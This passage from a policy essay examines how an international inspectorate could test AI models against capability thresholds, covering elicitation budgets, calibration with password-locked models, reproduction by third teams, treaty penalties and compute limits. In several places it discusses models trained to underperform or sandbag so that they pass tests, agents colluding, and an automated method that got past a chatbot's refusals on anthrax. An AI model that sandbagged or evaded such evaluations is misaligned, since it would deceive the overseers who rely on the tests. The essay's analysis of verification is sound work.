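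The software would also come from leading members of the network, though this is a smaller problem. The pilot used two testing platforms, AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, and anyone can read the code of both. If inspectors ran the same test on both platforms, they could catch errors like the one in Singapore's first GSM8K result.

An inspectorate that relied on national testing bodies would also depend on what their governments let them publish. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while officials carried out the new executive order. A letter of 26 June from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised the matter with the National Cyber Director and the White House's science adviser. If an inspectorate depended on CAISI for results on American models, other states could not tell whether a missing finding meant that the models had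 passed or that Washington had blocked publication.

Britain has some claim to host an inspectorate because it has the largest testing body and, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*, coordinates the international network. But it is a close American ally, and its access to models depends on American companies. Britain's AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it has no power to demand the next model. A treaty would have to give an inspectorate that power, whichever country hosted it.

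Inspectors from weaker states could make the results more credible even before they were trained to lead a test. In the third joint exercise, Kenya and South Korea analysed transcripts without running any of the hacking tests. If an inspectorate reported that a Chinese model had broken into a simulated network, a Kenyan analyst could confirm this from the transcript. The same analyst would find it much harder to vouch for a finding that the model could not break in, because that requires knowing which methods the American and British experts could have tried but did not.

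## Rules that limit both parties' influence on the result

A neutral inspectorate would still have to decide how hard to test a model and what to do when a party disputes the finding. If an agreement leaves these decisions open, the inspected party and the rival will both try to influence them. Six rules could limit their influence. No known agreement between states applies any of these rules to AI. Most have a precedent in arms control or in European rules for AI developers, but how they would work under a capability threshold has to be inferred.

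### Effort set by a realistic attacker

An agreement can define the intended effort by naming the potential misusers it is meant to guard against and requiring testers to work as hard as they would, but no harder. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets such a minimum but no maximum. Developers that sign must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario", and match the model's expected use, for example by giving it equivalent tools. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text.

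The requirement to match expected use would probably have settled the dispute over GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI expects customers to use retained reasoning and compaction, so the 98.6% score would count instead of the 62.7% score.

But the Code sets only a minimum level of effort, which makes sense for a developer that might otherwise do too little when testing its own model. Because the Code defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, a rival could use the same wording to justify almost any amount of effort, so a treaty would also need to set a maximum.

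The parties would also disagree about what kind of attacker to assume. Under the Code, developers write their own risk scenarios. An inspected party with the same freedom might choose a lone amateur, while a rival would choose an army. The Code is more specific about attackers who might steal a model. It describes outside groups as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The passage on elicitation contains no such figures, but treaty drafters could borrow these.

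Even then, someone would have to translate the description of the attacker into a token budget for the test. If the group spent a tenth of its money, €100,000, on tokens, it could buy roughly 500B at the prices AISI paid for its hacking tests, with a euro worth about a dollar. A rival would allow all 500B for each task, since the attackers need only one operation to succeed. The inspected party would divide them among the test's 100 tasks, leaving 5B for each. With b at 0.5 in the earlier budget formula, that hundredfold difference would raise a score from 38% to 62%.

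Developers' own practice wouldn't settle the matter. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed about their leading models with this part of the Code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported elicitation methods. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are marked "Not Mentioned", which doesn't prove that they made no effort at elicitation. OpenAI gave its model 12 attempts at some hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind used 10 to 50. If the best attempt counts, a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would score 46% with 12 attempts and 92% with 50.

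Whether a state with few experts can test to the required standard depends largely on which attacker the parties choose. If they choose a group of ten professionals, the state could probably assemble an equally good team, perhaps with borrowed staff. If they choose an army with its own AI laboratory, only the leading states could meet the standard.

### A lower threshold for a cheaper test

The parties could instead keep a fixed reference protocol with a small budget and lower the threshold to make up for it. In the worked example, they intended to forbid models that score 50% with 100M tokens per task, but the protocol allows only 1M. The score that triggers a finding of violation is then

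logit(trigger) = logit(threshold) − b · log10(intended budget / test budget)

With b at 0.5, this is 0 − 0.5 × 2 = −1, which corresponds to 27%. Inspectors would report a violation at 27%, because a model that scores 27% with 1M tokens should reach 50% with 100M.

The Code contains a looser version of this idea. Developers must leave a safety margin for under-elicitation when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, but the Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. Stelling and colleagues also want thresholds to include safety margins, because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly.

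Neither party can change the effort once the protocol is fixed, so they would argue about b instead. The inspected party would favour a low value and a rival a high one, since the trigger is 40% when b is 0.2 and 12% when b is 1. Arguing about b is better than arguing about the budget, because testers can measure b on models that both sides can run, much as seismologists could measure the correction for Semipalatinsk.

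The rule fails when models respond differently to a larger budget. All four models below face the 27% trigger:

| b | Score at 1M | Score at 100M (intended) | Result with a 27% trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 50% | violation, correctly |
| 0.8 | 17% | 50% | missed violation |
| 1.0 | 12% | 50% | missed violation |
| 0.2 | 29% | 38% | false alarm |

Lowering the trigger to 17% would catch the model with a b of 0.8, but it would also fail a model with a b of 0.5 that scores 20% at 1M and only 40% at 100M. A developer that knew the protocol could train its models to work slowly, so that most of their gains came between 1M and 100M tokens. AISI found that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones, so even without such training, a trigger based on last year's models would tend to miss violations by this year's.

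Inspectors could estimate b for each model by testing at 1M and 10M tokens. The model with a b of 0.8 would score 17% at 1M and 31% at 10M, which extrapolates to 50% at 100M. But extrapolating magnifies random error. With 200 separate tasks at each budget, the standard error of the predicted score is about 9 points, compared with 3.5 points for a direct test at 100M.

At AISI's prices, that direct test would cost about $4,000, so governments have little reason to extrapolate just to save tokens. A lowered threshold is more useful as a substitute for something a weaker state can't buy, such as three months' work by an expert team. But the benefit of such work probably varies between models even more than the benefit of extra tokens does.

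For hacking, the correction might be too large to be practical. AISI's illustration implies a b of about 1.5, which would put the trigger at 5%. On a test of 200 tasks, a model would fail if it solved ten, and chance alone would typically change the count by about three.

A state with few experts could run the protocol cheaply and check every score. It would find the value of b harder to check if a rival's laboratories had made the measurements, so it would need access to the models used for those measurements.

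### A third team that repeats the finding

Another rule lets both parties test the model, but a violation counts only if a third team reproduces it from the accuser's written method. The inspected party could then gain little by negotiating a weak test, because the inspecting party would run its own. The inspecting party couldn't rely on a result that only its own staff can produce.

The Code suitably defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent results with the same data, code and test conditions. A developer can show it by, for example, securely giving the EU's AI Office its test code and elicitation techniques. A rival could likewise give its harness to the third team without publishing a hacking tool.

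In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts examined when it is safe to depend on evidence from people with a stake in the outcome. In their model, these people can withhold facts but can't lie about the ones they report.

A sophisticated decision-maker may need only one informed party, because it can assume the worst about whatever that party leaves out. Suppose a developer knows its model's score at 100M tokens and can prove it. If the inspectorate treats silence as a violation, every developer with a score below the 50% limit has a reason to disclose it, and only developers over the limit stay silent.

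A naive decision-maker needs competition between informed parties. It will decide correctly if every possible mistake would harm at least one of them, and that party can prove the truth. A capability threshold seems to meet this condition, because a missed violation harms the rival and a false alarm harms the inspected party.

Both results depend on the parties knowing the facts and being able to prove them. Elicitation often doesn't meet these conditions. A rival can show with a transcript that a model has a skill, but the inspected party can't show that its model lacks one. A party with weak testers may not know the facts, so its silence about a rival's model could mean either that the model complies or that the testers missed a violation. Assuming the worst when a developer reports no result at 100M tokens would punish developers that never ran that test as well as those hiding a bad result.

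Unequal skill therefore makes the competition one-sided. Suppose State A's testers detect 90% of real violations, State B's detect 20%, and the third team reproduces 90% of each side's correct findings. Each state's testers and the third team together then catch 81% of violations by B but only 18% of violations by A. With the payoffs used earlier and few false alarms, cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors catch more than about a third of violations, so the rule deters B but not A.

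Reproduction also has a weakness that affects strong and weak states alike. If the written method gives the model the answer, the third team will give it the answer too by following the method. The team would also have to check whether the method reveals a capability the model already has or adds a new one.

The third team could also be biased. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires both the inspected party and the party that asked for the inspection to approve the inspectors. Parties to an AI agreement could choose the third team this way, though the inspected party might then reject whoever is best at elicitation.

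### Calibrating teams on known models

An inspectorate could measure each team's skill before relying on its results. It would give the teams models whose capabilities it already knows and record how much of each capability each team finds. The 1988 joint nuclear experiment calibrated methods in a similar way. Password-locked models would suit this purpose. The test models should also include some that have no hidden capabilities, to show how often a team suspects concealment where there is none.

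Testing bodies already study elicitation itself. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* treats rigorous elicitation as a way to calibrate risk assessments, and stresses that it helps testers avoid underestimating a model's capabilities. An inspectorate would also need to check for overestimates.

In the earlier example, A's testers got 62% from a model by adding 1.5 to its log-odds, and B's got 38% from an identical one by adding 0.5. Suppose the parties intended an effort that adds 0.75. After calibration, the inspectorate would subtract 0.75 from the log-odds that A's team reported and add 0.25 to those from B's team. Both models would then score 44% and pass.

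This limits the rival's influence because a stronger team no longer produces a higher reported score. It also limits the influence an inspected party gains by sending a weak team to test its own model. B benefits because its lack of skill no longer makes A's models look safer than they are.

But a team that recognised the calibration models could cheat. If A's testers held back on those models and added only 1 to the log-odds, the inspectorate would subtract 0.25 instead of 0.75. A could then test B's model at full strength and get a corrected score of 56%, which would be a false alarm. Hiding the calibration models among real ones would make this harder, but experienced testers might still recognise them by their style or mistakes.

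The corrections would also be imprecise. With 200 tasks, the measured effect of a team's work has a standard error of about 0.2 in log-odds, or 5 percentage points for a model that scores near 50%. A team's skill may not carry over from one model to another, so the calibration set should include models from every major developer. Even the "known" capability of an ordinary model is only the best result anyone has obtained so far.

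### Proficiency tests, training and shared agents

An agreement could require every team to meet a minimum standard instead of correcting the results of weak teams. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the inspectorate for the Chemical Weapons Convention, does this for laboratories. When samples need off-site analysis, it sends them to at least two designated laboratories in its member states.

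To earn and keep that status, a laboratory has to do well in regular proficiency tests. In each test, it has 15 days to identify chemicals that the organisers have secretly added to samples. A laboratory that reports a chemical that isn't there fails, so reporting every possible chemical is a poor strategy. The organisation also offers training to chemists from countries with weaker laboratories.

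An AI inspectorate could test its teams in the same way, using models instead of chemical samples. It would fail any team that missed a hidden capability or reported one that the model didn't have. This standard would exclude both an inspected party's incompetent testers and a rival's careless ones. If no training were offered, though, the standard could leave B with no qualified team and A with most of the approved testers.

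Elicitation skills also go out of date faster than most methods of chemical analysis. A team that passed last year might not know which settings suit a new model. The inspectorate would have to write new tests several times a year, and would probably depend on experts from the leading states to do so.

AI agents could spread expertise faster than training courses could. An agent could try thousands of prompts, read the transcripts, rewrite the harness and try again without a specialist directing each step. Software can already do part of this work. AISI's testers used an automated algorithm to get past a chatbot's refusals on anthrax.

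Suppose a shared agent adds 1.25 to a model's log-odds no matter who runs it, and A's experts can add another 0.25 while B's can add nothing. The two teams would score identical models at 62% and 56%, instead of 62% and 38%. With a threshold of 50%, they would now agree that both models are violations. No known study has measured whether an agent would narrow the gap between government teams this much.

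B would have to trust whoever built the agent. If an American company supplied it, the Chinese government could reasonably worry that the agent would test American models less thoroughly or send information about Chinese models to the US government. The Code lists "colluding" with other AI systems among the tendencies that developers should consider as sources of risk. An open-weight agent would let every party run its own copy, but nobody can reliably read a model's intentions from its weights.

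Each state could instead supply an agent, and the inspectorate could run both on every model and take the higher score. China would not have to trust the American agent to find American violations, because its own agent would be looking for them too. This is again the competition that Milgrom and Roberts describe, and it works badly if one agent is much better than the other.

Automation would not prevent over-elicitation. A capable agent might solve part of the task itself, so inspectors would have to run it both alone and with a weaker model for comparison. The agent might also accuse honest developers, as the automated analyst did in the sandbagging contest run by Taylor and colleagues. If developers had copies of the agent, they could train their models to do badly on the prompts it tends to use.

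The agreement might even forbid the best elicitation agents, because a system that can draw expert hacking out of other models may itself be capable of expert hacking. The parties would then need an exemption for the inspectorate's agent, and the state that built it would know how to build a forbidden model.

### Penalties for abuse and obstruction

The remaining rule penalizes bad-faith accusations. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, any party may request an on-site inspection, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must approve it. If the council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or stops an inspection for that reason, it may charge the requesting state for the preparations or suspend that state's right to request inspections or to sit on the council. The treaty has not entered into force, so nobody knows whether the council would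 use these powers against a major state.

A penalty aimed at a powerful rival can silence a weak one. Suppose the third team wrongly confirms one in five of A's false accusations, and that A pays a penalty C for each of the others. A gains 1 point from a false alarm, so a false accusation is worth

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × C

on average. A stops making them if C is above 0.25. B's testers detect some real violations but describe their methods poorly, so the third team confirms only one in ten of B's true accusations. B gains 2 points when it does, and a true accusation is worth

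0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × C

B stops making true accusations if C is above 0.22, so any penalty large enough to deter A's false accusations would also deter B's true ones.

To avoid this, the council could punish only misconduct, such as hiding part of the method or altering transcripts, rather than every failure to reproduce a result. Misconduct is harder to prove than a failure to reproduce, because a rival that makes many mistaken accusations may sincerely fear missing a violation.

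Scher and colleagues would cap challenge inspections, which examine suspected sites, at 20 a year in any one party's territory. The cap limits harassment without requiring anyone to judge the inspecting party's motives. But their draft requires consensus on an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of itself. This gives the inspected party far more influence than the test ban treaty does.

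The inspected party should face penalties too, or it could refuse to cooperate. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that inspectors could presume a violation when a party won't cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or treat the refusal itself as a violation. An agreement would have to define cooperation carefully, because an honest state may have good reasons to refuse a demand for its model weights.

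The Code restrains both sides in a more modest way. Developers may not normally delay outside evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, and may not retaliate against the evaluators. Evaluators lose that protection if they use their findings to threaten a developer. A treaty could apply a similar condition to a rival that offers to drop an accusation in return for looser export controls.

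### Limiting computing power instead

All these rules try to make a disputed measurement more reliable. An agreement could avoid most of the dispute by limiting something that doesn't depend on elicitation. Scher and colleagues propose limits on the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model:

| Type of training | Operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| new models | above 10^24 | forbidden |
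| further training of models that predate the agreement | above 10^23 | forbidden |
| any training below those limits | above 10^22 | inspectors must approve and may monitor it |

A better prompt or harness can't change how many operations it took to train a model. Inspectors can compare a developer's account with the number of chips it has, how long they ran and how much power they used. Under the draft, states would have to declare every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

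Checking this isn't easy yet. Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI, but expect that a determined state could evade the technical ones until research advances. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need less preparation. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes current pilots, including the company's own system for rerunning computations on a rack of chips to check what they did. Amodo sells hardware engineering for this purpose, so it has a reason to be optimistic.

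Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities rather than computing power, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it. They therefore use computing power as a proxy, although this forbids large models without dangerous skills, unless the inspectorate grants an exemption, and permits small models with them.

The limit also becomes looser as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a developer could stay within 10^24 operations and build a model that would have needed 9 × 10^24 at the start. They propose banning research that makes training more efficient, which means monitoring thousands of researchers. An agreement that limited capability instead could allow that research.

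The European Union has had the opposite problem with a computing threshold. It presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risks. The chairs who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years. Among other remedies, they suggest thresholds that take capabilities into account.

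A training limit also cannot control what happens to a model after training. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and many of them are open-weight. Anyone can give these models more tokens without further training, or write a better harness for them, as the Naptime project did for GPT-4 Turbo.

Scher and colleagues expect numerical limits to prevent disputes over qualitative wording, and they cite the 150 kt limit on nuclear tests as a precedent. The long argument over Soviet test yields shows that numerical limits can cause disputes too. A limit on computing operations should cause fewer, because the count has a true value and states need fewer rare experts to check it.

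States with few experts would still have reason to object to this draft, which requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve any training run above 10^22 operations. Even a rival that tests models poorly could therefore stop a third country from training one.

The draft also keeps some elicitation. It provides for testing models trained with 10^22 to 10^24 operations, and the inspectorate may order a pause if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The developer of such a model would again have reason to prefer a weak test, and its rivals a strong one.
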